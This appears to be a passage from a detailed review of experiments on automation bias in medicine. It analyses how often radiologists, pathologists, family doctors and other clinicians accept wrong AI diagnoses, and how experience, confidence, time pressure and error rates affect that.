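Radiologists let through half of the wrong diagnoses in their own field, even though the format made this easier to avoid than in the mammography experiments. Physicians said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, and disagreeing with a wrong one counted as correct even if the alternative they offered was also wrong. This task resembles a reviewer's decision to approve or reject finished work.

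This study also had no group without advice, and some physicians would have reached the wrong diagnosis alone. In one case, physicians were fairly accurate even with wrong advice. In two others, they were much less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice. The disease in those two cases was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers of chest X-rays are known to overlook. Wrong advice seems to do the most harm when an expert has to search for the evidence against it.

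The radiologists rated the quality of advice labelled as coming from an AI about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than identical advice labelled as coming from Dr. Johnson. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. Yet the radiologists' diagnoses depended on the advice to a similar extent under both labels. An expert's stated scepticism about AI is therefore poor evidence that they will resist its mistakes.

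Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found something similar when they tried to change radiologists' attitudes. Before reading the mammograms, some participants watched a video about the potential of medical AI, some watched one about its pitfalls, and others saw both sides or no video. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. This suggests that distrust is not enough to protect people, since the group that had just heard about the pitfalls should otherwise have done better.

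The X-ray experiment is good evidence that much of the influence comes from receiving advice at all, but it can't show that the source makes no difference. Radiologists made only about 138 decisions with wrong advice under each source label. If those decisions are treated as independent, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of up to about 12 percentage points. It also described the AI and the colleague as having the same reputation, but their reputations may differ in practice.

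Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can discuss the answer. A program may instead offer a diagnosis on every case before the physician has formed a view. A colleague's mistake might be just as persuasive as a program's, but doctors will encounter far fewer mistakes from colleagues before forming their own view. This also means a second human reviewer won't necessarily help if that person sees the first reviewer's verdict before looking at the case.

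### Clinicians who had worked without AI first

A German experiment on wounds comes closer to measuring the harm, because its participants began without AI. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, first asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge without AI whether photographs showed maceration, the softening of skin at a wound's edge from too much moisture. The participants then judged images with an AI recommendation, making 1,338 decisions in all. Compared with the baseline, accuracy rose when the recommendation was right and fell when it was wrong, with no clear difference overall.

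The abstract says that participants were ten times more likely to be correct when the recommendation was right, but the figure is an odds ratio, so it means ten times the odds, not ten times the probability. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper from the same team (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues), describes the same design with 210 participants and gives a percentage that is easier to interpret. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told the participants that any could be. Participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, with each "not sure" answer counted as half an agreement.

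That puts accuracy with wrong advice at about 61%, or odds of roughly 1.6 to 1. With correct advice, the odds were ten times as high, at about 16 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 94%. Participants were about one and a half times as likely to be right with correct advice as with wrong advice.

In the team's companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, healthcare professionals working alone were right on 79% of images, which gives an estimate of the unaided baseline. If the images in the experiment were about as difficult, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points and right advice raised it by 15. With equal numbers of each, the two effects nearly cancel out, which matches the unclear overall result. These figures combine three papers and are approximate, but they suggest that a little over half of the 33-point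 gap came from wrong advice lowering accuracy.

The correct answer is less certain here than in a study with biopsies. Busch, Kücking and Hübner report in *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care* that clinicians' agreement on maceration has a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some participants who accepted a "wrong" recommendation may therefore have disagreed with the experts who set the standard. The researchers reduced this problem by having specialists at two university hospitals assess the images independently beforehand.

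The two wound papers also offer evidence on whether trust in AI makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. In the 2026 analysis, trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy once other characteristics were taken into account. In the earlier paper, people agreed with about 2.5 percentage points more of the system's mistakes for each extra point they gave its benefits on a seven-point scale. But they gave those ratings after the task, and people who had agreed with the system throughout may have found it useful for that reason. The association therefore doesn't show that a favourable opinion made them easier to mislead.

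### From cause to frequency

In the X-ray experiment and the Pakistani trial, experts were randomly assigned to receive wrong advice, so there is little doubt that wrong advice makes experts do much worse than right advice does. The wound experiment is weaker evidence that wrong advice also makes them do worse than they would with no advice.

How often this happens in practice depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the wound experiment, half of the recommendations were wrong, but the AI model in the companion study was right on 90% of images. If clinicians used that model and responded to its advice exactly as the participants did, they would be misled less often than the participants were.

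| | Half of the advice wrong | One-tenth of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 79% | 79% |
| Accuracy with right advice | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 61% | 61% |
| Accuracy overall with AI | 78% | 91% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 images | 20 | 4 |

At the lower error rate, the AI clearly benefits patients, although the clinicians still catch only about 61% of its mistakes. The experiment's overall result would therefore greatly underestimate accuracy in a clinic.

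In practice, the clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of errors, since people may grow less watchful when errors are rare. Dratsch and colleagues gave the program a good record on the first 10 mammograms, but it was still wrong on 24% of all 50. None of these studies varied the error rate, so they can't show how much it affects the share of errors caught.

Planted mistakes may also differ from real ones. Researchers choose them to be plausible and, often, to matter. The wrong diagnoses in the X-ray experiment had passed a review by specialists and came with supporting findings, which may make them more convincing than ordinary software mistakes. Some real mistakes, though, may be harder to catch than any a researcher would invent. Making an error bigger does not guarantee that experts will notice it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made two of their eight wrong suggestions two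 categories off instead of one, and these produced the largest average errors in the radiologists' grades. The radiologists clearly did not dismiss these two suggestions, although a bigger error in the advice would raise the average even if fewer people followed it.

The participants also knew that no patient would suffer from a wrong answer. The X-ray experiment took 10 to 15 minutes online, with a raffle as the reward. Responsibility for real patients might make physicians more careful, though a full day's caseload might make them less careful. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

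Realistic error rates would make the experiments much longer. Each radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions from a program that errs on one mammogram in 50. That would take about 13 hours at the pace of the radiologists in the related study.

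## Experiments in which a real system made its own mistakes

With a real program, the experiment would take even longer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe supposes that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. If a program missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would have to read about 35,000 mammograms to see 14 of the missed cancers. To avoid this, researchers run the program on old mammograms with known outcomes and create a short test that overrepresents the ones it got wrong. The mistakes are genuine, but the researchers still decide how common they are.

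### Cancers that the program left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, ran such an experiment with 10 readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI program from Lunit. The program scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100, and it marked every region that scored at least 10.

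Tissue samples or three years of follow-up had shown that 40 of the women had cancer and 20 did not. The program missed 14 of the cancers and raised a false alarm for 14 of the healthy women, so it was wrong about almost half of the women.

| Mammograms | What the readers had to do | Median without AI | Median with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the program missed | Recall the woman for more tests | 71% | 39% |
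| 14 healthy women with a false alarm | Clear her | 21% | 39% |

Working alone, the median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers. With the program, the median was between five and six. The same readers had already judged the same images unaided, so the drop of 32 percentage points shows how much worse they did with the program than alone, which the mammography experiments with invented suggestions couldn't show. The readers would have caught most of the program's misses without it, but when they used it, the number they caught fell by nearly half.

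The missed cancers are omission errors. Readers also recalled fewer healthy women than before. If automation bias worked the same way in both directions, the false alarms should have caused commission errors and increased those recalls.

### Why the false alarms seemed harmless

Part of the explanation may be that a wrong mark takes less work to catch than a missed cancer. A mark shows the reader where to look, and an experienced reader can often judge one spot in a few seconds. To find a cancer the program didn't mark, the reader has to search the whole image as if the program weren't there. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, where wrong advice did the most harm when the disease was in a place readers tend to overlook.

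Taib and colleagues give a similar account in comments quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). They suggest that readers searched less when the program failed to highlight the right area, and that the readers reviewed false marks quickly and superficially. But superficial review would better explain why the false marks did no harm than why the readers improved.

An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests another explanation for the asymmetry. Six of the ten readers working alone marked something for recall on one healthy woman's mammogram. After the program put three marks on the images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers marked something for recall. The researchers counted any mark by the program as a false alarm, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance.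 If many of the 14 false alarms were like this one, the readers improved by following the program, and the asymmetry partly reflects where the researchers drew the line between an alarm and an all-clear.

The false alarms also could not have done much harm. The median reader had cleared only three of these 14 women unaided, presumably because whatever set off the program looked suspicious to people too. Following every false alarm could therefore have lowered specificity on these cases by only 21 points, whereas sensitivity on the missed cancers could have fallen by 71.

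The data therefore don't fully support Hall's advice to radiologists that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to their judgement. Readers using the program still recalled between eight and nine of the 14 healthy women. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms made inexperienced readers more suspicious of healthy arteries.

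*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives better evidence that experts can reject an AI's false alarms. In double reading, two readers judge each mammogram, and in this study the first reader was either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, so its additional mistakes gave the second reader a specific place to check. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the second readers did not catch enough of these extra mistakes.

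Taib and colleagues advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Some of that difference may arise because images with many marks are harder to read. Both pieces of advice are difficult to follow at once, because the simplest way to make a given program miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold for showing a mark, which adds marks. The threshold in this experiment was already 10 out of 100.

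### What the eye tracker can explain

The eye-tracking data explain less of the loss than the radiologist Filippo Pesapane suggests in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, which says they "explained the mechanism". On the cancers that the program missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, this is a drop from about 12 fixations to 11. The fixation rate fell by 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by 45%. If the readers had only dropped one fixation in 16 at random, the share found should have fallen far less.

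The average could hide a larger change at the lesion itself. Researchers who study missed findings separate search errors, where the reader never looks at the lesion, from recognition errors, where the reader looks too briefly to register it, and decision errors, where the reader looks long enough but dismisses it. A fixation rate for the whole image can't distinguish these. The readers may have looked directly at a tumour, considered it, and dismissed it because the program had left it unmarked. Telling people to search more thoroughly would do little to prevent that kind of error.

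Fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false alarms, the images on which the readers improved. If the abstract is right, shorter fixations accompanied better results. That would still fit the explanation that people who look less find fewer things to worry about, real or not, but the measured changes are too small to support that explanation on their own.

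### What the fixed order leaves open

Every reader read the mammograms first without AI and then with it. They recalled fewer women in the second round in both groups of images, which could mean they had become more reluctant to recall anyone, perhaps because they decided after the first round that they were recalling too many. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

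Recalls of the 14 healthy women fell 18 points, from 79% to 61%. If a general reluctance to recall women caused all of that fall and affected the missed cancers equally, it would explain 18 of the 32 points lost on those cancers, leaving 14 attributable to the program. This rough correction is probably too large, because the program's low scores seem to have caused some of the fall among healthy women. Remembering the images would, if anything, have helped readers find the cancers the second time.

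Hall also quotes the researchers saying that gaze changed only when the program was wrong, which is evidence against the readers having been generally less attentive in the second round. This isn't decisive, because a correct mark attracts the eye and could offset reduced attention elsewhere. The six healthy women whom the program rightly left unmarked would have made a cleaner comparison, but six is very few, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also note that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study tested only one vendor's program. The program probably caused much of the loss, but 32 points is an uncertain estimate of how much.

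The estimate also comes from an unusual set of patients, since two-thirds of the women had cancer. Wolfe points out that readers miss more cancers as the disease becomes rarer. Both the 71% and the 39% may therefore be too high for routine screening, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

### When the program is nearly always right

A similar experiment a year earlier had a much better result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists, with a median of 12 years' experience, as they read mammograms from 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without it, both unaided and with a commercial AI program.

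| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area rose clearly, but the changes in sensitivity and specificity could be due to chance.

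With AI, the radiologists looked at about 14% less of the breast and spent longer on the lesions. The drop in coverage was more than twice the relative drop in fixation rate in the British study, though the two studies measured different things. A narrower search saves effort when the program marks the right place, but it raises the risk of missing a cancer somewhere else. Gommers and colleagues also sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no significant difference in any type between reading with and without AI.

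In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers suggests that readers probably felt reassured by a low score and moved on quickly, but looked again more carefully when the score was high. This is sensible when the program is good, but it could lead a reader to miss a cancer that the program had scored low.

The experiments differ mainly in how often the program was wrong. Wolfe observed in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the program alone did better than radiologists using it, so they would have gained by trusting it more. Taib and colleagues deliberately collected cases where trusting the program was a mistake.

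Both results can be true of the same reader. Suppose a program misses 5 cancers in 100, and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on those it misses, as in the British study. Readers then lose between one and two cancers. If the program's correct marks help them find seven more among the other 95, the net gain is more than five cancers, roughly what Gommers and colleagues measured. Gommers argues that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low because these programs perform as well as radiologists. That is a fair point about patients, but it concerns how often the program errs, not how well readers catch its errors.

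### Pathologists and a cell counter

Mammogram readers mostly choose between recalling a woman and clearing her. The pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues had to estimate the percentage of tumour cells, so they could move part of the way towards the program's estimate. The program made the kind of mistakes that real tools often make. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and then also used it on images from two other collections, one of them of bowel cancer.

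The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the program than without it. But in 67 of 560 estimates, the experts switched to the program's side of the 25% threshold for genetic testing, and more of these switches were wrong than right. They corrected a mistake in 29 and abandoned a right answer in 38, about 7% of all estimates. An AI can improve experts' estimates on average even if most of the decisions it overturns were right, because a correction from 70% to 60%, for example, reduces the average error without changing any decision.

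Rosbach and colleagues measured the program's influence by fitting a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the program's. The expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had 0.44, so the program influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own judgement did. Another measure of this influence, the normalised weight of advice, was similar at 0.51.

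The researchers then split the estimates by whether the program or the expert's unaided estimate had been closer to the truth. The program's weight was 0.74 when the program was closer and 0.30 when the expert was. Part of this difference would appear even if the experts had ignored the program, so not all of it reflects an ability to tell good advice from bad.

Sorting the estimates by how good the first one was exaggerates how well people tell good advice from bad, because estimates vary even without advice. Suppose an image contains 40% tumour cells, and a pathologist's estimates of it vary from day to day but average 40%. If the pathologist first estimates 30% and the program gives 42%, a second estimate made at the next session without advice would still average 40%. That is 10 of the 12 points towards the program's answer, so the advice would have an apparent weight of 0.83 despite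 having no influence. If the pathologist first estimates 40% and the program gives 60%, the second estimate would again average 40%, and the apparent weight would be zero.

For the same reason, the 0.30 is more informative than the 0.74. Ordinary variation tends to push the weight of bad advice towards zero, so a weight well above zero suggests that the experts moved towards worse answers. But the same features of an image may instead have misled both the experts and the program. Repeating the task without AI would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

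### The effect of a time limit

The time limit was a 10-second countdown on the screen.

| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight of the program's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right answers abandoned for the program's | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

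Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is thin. It comes from the 19 estimates in each condition that showed the bias, and their errors varied so widely (the standard deviations were 17 and 21 points) that the eight-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. The researchers described these figures but did not test them statistically. The equal counts don't rule out a difference in frequency either. With 280 estimates in each condition, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points, which is large compared with the observed rate of 7%.

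The finding that experts relied on the program somewhat more when hurried is better supported, because it draws on nearly all the estimates. The normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but modest increase. The program also seemed to reduce the effect of the time limit, since hurrying lowered the experts' accuracy by 1.7 points without the program and 0.5 points with it, although that difference was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown on each image poorly imitates a pathologist's working day, where the pressure comes from the number of samples still waiting.

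### Agreeing with an AI that nobody can see

The pathology study could not show how often experts would have made the same mistakes as the program without seeing its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to an answer, because the AI also ran when its output was hidden. The researchers picked 40 difficult cases, and thirteen family doctors from the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor saw an AI assistant's running list of likely diagnoses and suggested questions. In the other 120, the doctor could not see the assistant's diagnoses. Three family doctors then judged all the diagnoses without knowing whether the consulting doctor had seen the AI's list.

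The AI helped overall. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. The table shows which diagnosis they ranked first when the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Wrong AI diagnosis visible (51 consultations) | Wrong AI diagnosis hidden (47 consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
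| Correct | 6 (12%) | 14 (30%) |
| Wrong in some other way | 16 (31%) | 14 (30%) |

If the doctors had matched the visible diagnoses only as often as the hidden ones, there would have been about 21 matches instead of 29. By this estimate, about 70% of their agreement with the wrong AI would have occurred even if they hadn't seen its answer, so attributing all 29 matches to automation bias would overstate the bias more than threefold.

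The estimate is imprecise. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the odds of a match were 2.08 times as high when doctors could see the AI's diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (interval −3 to 37). The data are compatible with the AI having no influence, and also with its influence causing well over half of the matches.

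Only the matches in the top row come directly from the researchers' safety analysis. The researchers also report how many first diagnoses were correct overall and how many matched a correct AI diagnosis. The other two rows are calculated from these figures by subtraction, assuming that a match with a correct diagnosis was itself correct. They suggest that seeing the wrong diagnosis drew doctors away from correct answers, not just from other wrong ones. This is also tentative, because the difference between 12% and 30% is only borderline significant even if the consultations are treated as independent, and they weren't, since the same doctors and cases recur.

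Doctors and an AI whose list they couldn't see could make the same mistakes because the AI had no access to the case notes and heard only the conversation, which the doctor steered. A doctor who suspects the wrong disease early on will ask about its symptoms and may never mention the ones that would point elsewhere, so the AI gets the same one-sided evidence. When the list is visible, the doctor then sees a diagnosis that looks like independent confirmation but rests on the doctor's own questions. A visible list may also change what the doctor asks next.

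In the same counts, when the AI was right, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its diagnosis in 82% of consultations if they could see it and 64% if they could not. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points, roughly as much as when the AI was wrong. But it removed about half of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred with right diagnoses, compared with a little over a quarter of those with wrong ones, so the doctors seem to have had some ability to tell the two apart.

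The AI's effect also varied with the difficulty of the case. In the hardest quarter of consultations, doctors were 44 points more likely to list the correct diagnosis with the AI than without it, but in the easiest quarter they were about 8 points less likely to. The loss on easy cases may come from how the researchers ranked difficulty, which was by how well doctors did without AI. A case on which those doctors happened to do well would count as easy, and the doctors with AI would look worse by comparison even if the AI had no effect. If the loss is real, it is bad news for oversight, because doctors need an AI least on easy cases and are best placed to correct it there.

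## Which experts are most easily swayed

Wrong AI advice sways even experienced doctors, although they find more cases easy and so should be better at correcting an AI. According to Sánchez, experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment but did not remove it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, experienced screening readers still missed many cancers that they had caught alone.

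Experience could protect doctors from wrong AI advice in two ways. It could give them the knowledge to keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, while still accepting help on other cases. It could also make them distrust the tool, so that they keep their right answers but reject good advice too. Researchers can't tell these apart by counting only how often doctors reject wrong advice, so they also need to measure how often the same doctors accept right advice.

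### False alarms on brain scans

The best evidence that experience protects experts against wrong AI advice comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists, three at each of three experience levels, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, so each experience group gave 30 ratings of these false alarms.

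| Group | Rated "certainly not present" without AI | Rated "certainly not present" with the false alarm | Recommended a follow-up MRI scan, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (at most a year of neuroradiology) | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9, then 21 |
| Moderately experienced (certified radiologists) | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7, then 9 |
| Very experienced (certified neuroradiologists) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8, then 6 |

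Only the change among the inexperienced readers was statistically significant.

The inexperienced readers probably knew less than the specialists, even though all three groups dismissed these spots about equally often without AI. On their own, the inexperienced readers found only 69% of the real aneurysms, compared with 94% for the very experienced readers, so some of their "certainly not present" ratings may mean that they hadn't noticed anything. Most of the false marks were on loops in a vessel or on the funnel-shaped base of a branch. A neuroradiologist recognises these structures, but a beginner whose attention the program draws to one may not be able to tell it from an aneurysm. If so, knowledge protected the specialists, not distrust of the program. The inexperienced readers also had the most to gain from the program, and with its help they found every real aneurysm.

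The experiment tested resistance to false alarms, which Taib's readers also handled much better than missed cancers. Experience may help less when the program misses something. Many of the radiologists said they weren't worried about aneurysms the program might miss, because they assumed the company had designed it to miss very few. Even the very experienced readers cut their average reading time from 154 to 118 seconds when they used the program.

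Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. An expert can therefore disbelieve the AI's answer and still act on it.

### Losing as many right answers as the beginners

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) used much larger groups in an experiment on ear infections. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection, or fluid without an acute infection. They then judged the same photographs again with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was wrong for three photographs.

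| Clinical experience | Participants | Accuracy before and after wrong advice | Accuracy before and after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35%, then 17% | 69%, then 83% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40%, then 24% | 64%, then 81% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42%, then 27% | 67%, then 83% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56%, then 36% | 71%, then 87% |

The most experienced doctors lost 20 percentage points of accuracy after wrong suggestions, more than any other group, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that the suggestions did not mislead them. These doctors were 21 points more accurate than the students before the wrong advice and 19 points more accurate after it, so their whole advantage came from knowing more at the start.

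The conclusion seems to rest on a ratio that the researchers call automation bias. They take a value above 1 as a sign of being misled. The ratio for all participants was 1.2, which matches the 174 right answers that people abandoned after wrong advice divided by the 148 they kept. The most experienced doctors had a ratio of 0.9, and the students had a ratio of 1.4. If the ratio means the same for each group, these doctors abandoned about 47% of their right answers after wrong advice and the students about 58%, so experience helped, but not by much.

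The experienced doctors showed no sign of distrusting the AI, since correct advice improved their accuracy by 16 points and the students' by 14. No group judged the photographs twice without AI, so some of the abandoned answers may have been second thoughts that the advice didn't cause. Everyone saw the same three wrong suggestions, on photographs that were harder than average, so other mistakes might have produced a different pattern.

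### The cost of resisting

Qualified radiographers were also swayed somewhat less by AI than students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. The 54 students and 40 radiographers judged X-rays of arms and hands with help from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Students said they had changed their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 32.7% of the time, and radiographers 19.3%.

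The radiographers trusted the AI less than the students did while using it, rating it 3.0 out of 5 against the students' 3.5. Their accuracy still rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right, slightly more than the students' 13.0. If they had simply been more suspicious, they should have gained less. They seem to have changed their minds less often but judged better when to do so.

The evidence for this is weak. The radiographers made only 39 decisions after a wrong AI diagnosis, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The published losses are averages across examinations. Pooling all the answers instead gives losses of about six points for students and four for radiographers. Over 40% of participants used a phone, which is poorly suited to looking for fractures.

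A study of autism diagnosis looks more like a case of distrust. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that highlights relevant behaviour in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. The participants were 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training and 10 who had not.

| | Training completed | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
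| Right decision without the software | 15 of 22 (68%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Right decision when the software was right | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Right decision when the software was wrong | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The two groups did about equally well without AI advice, so the trained clinicians had no obvious advantage in knowledge. They resisted wrong suggestions better than the other group but did worse when the suggestions were right. Leroy and colleagues describe this as productive scepticism that could sometimes become excessive.

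But only ten decisions involved wrong advice, and six of those were about the same child. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in that child's notes saying the child had autism, while the software suggested the child did not. Two of the four trained clinicians who saw the software's suggestion still decided wrongly, as did both of those who read the notes without the suggestion. A couple of different answers would change the result completely.

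AI had a drawback for experts and no visible benefit in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how four experts and 18 other endoscopists judged videos of the condition, first alone and then with AI.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
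|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses abandoned after wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected after right advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |

The experts gave up right answers about as often as the others did, but corrected fewer of their own mistakes. They were as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, so their extra caution did not help them tell good advice from bad.

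That ten-point difference in corrections could be chance. The significant difference that Roser and colleagues report concerns the decisions that people changed when the AI was right. Five of the experts' 21 changes went from right to wrong, compared with six of the non-experts' 76. The experts' first diagnoses were also only slightly more accurate, with 71% right, compared with 68% for the non-experts. The experts had practiced for longer and treated more patients, but on these videos that gave them little extra knowledge to help them resist wrong advice.

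### How few experts there are

Most claims about how experts respond to wrong advice depend on a handful of people.

| Experiment | People in the most experienced group | Their decisions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Brain aneurysms | 3 | 30 |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 4 | 42 |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 5 | 60 |
| Autism | 11 | 6 |
| Ear infections | 34 | 102 |
| Radiography | 40 | 39 |

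In a group of three or four, one unusually stubborn or trusting person can determine the result, and giving that person more cases doesn't fix this. The two largest groups are also the broadest. The radiographers include people in their first year of work, and Hedman and colleagues note that years in practice are not the same as experience with eardrums.

The results fit the idea that experience protects people mainly by helping them know the right answer themselves. The evidence that it also makes them suspicious of AI when they should be is much weaker. If the idea is right, a reviewer's accuracy on similar cases without AI should be a better predictor than seniority of how well they will catch the AI's mistakes.

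### Confidence, attitudes and AI training

Confidence in one's own judgement may also matter. In their review, Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which people with higher self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. The Barrett's study suggests that unsure people are easier to sway in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 9, examiners' average confidence was 2.8 in the right diagnoses they later abandoned and 3.4 in the wrong ones they later corrected. Confidence should help when it comes from knowing the answer, but without that knowledge it would just make someone harder to correct.

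People's confidence also doesn't reveal when an AI has misled them. In the ear-infection experiment, wrong advice cut accuracy from 41% to 25%, but average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. The clinicians in the autism study were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. An oversight process that asked reviewers to flag decisions they felt unsure about would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

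Attitudes to AI are an even less reliable guide to which experts are swayed. Jackson and colleagues found that people with negative attitudes agreed with AI recommendations less often, but none of the studies they reviewed tested whether attitudes affected performance. The link with agreement is also inconsistent. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI but still followed it.

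There is little evidence that AI training protects people either. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a 2026 study using written cases, found that physicians who had used AI before were more confident in their decisions and viewed AI support more favourably. The paper cites this as a reason to train physicians, but neither outcome measures whether they catch mistakes, and a more favourable view of AI could make them check it less. The physicians in the Lahore trial had 20 hours of training on language models, and errors in the advice still lowered their scores considerably.

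### Doctors who cannot use what they know

If knowledge protects doctors, they should lose that protection when they know nothing about the disease. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) created this situation with an invented disease and drug. They recruited physicians through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

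The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients, from 0 to 100 | 70 | 68 |
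| Judged effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct answer for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better for the "high sensitivity" group. In the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. An earlier study by the same team had found the same pattern in members of the public. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' reported attitudes to AI nor how reliable they said this one was made a significant difference to how they treated the two groups.

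Physicians who followed the AI also missed some of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated. That is too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug, which a physician needs to know to judge whether the drug works.

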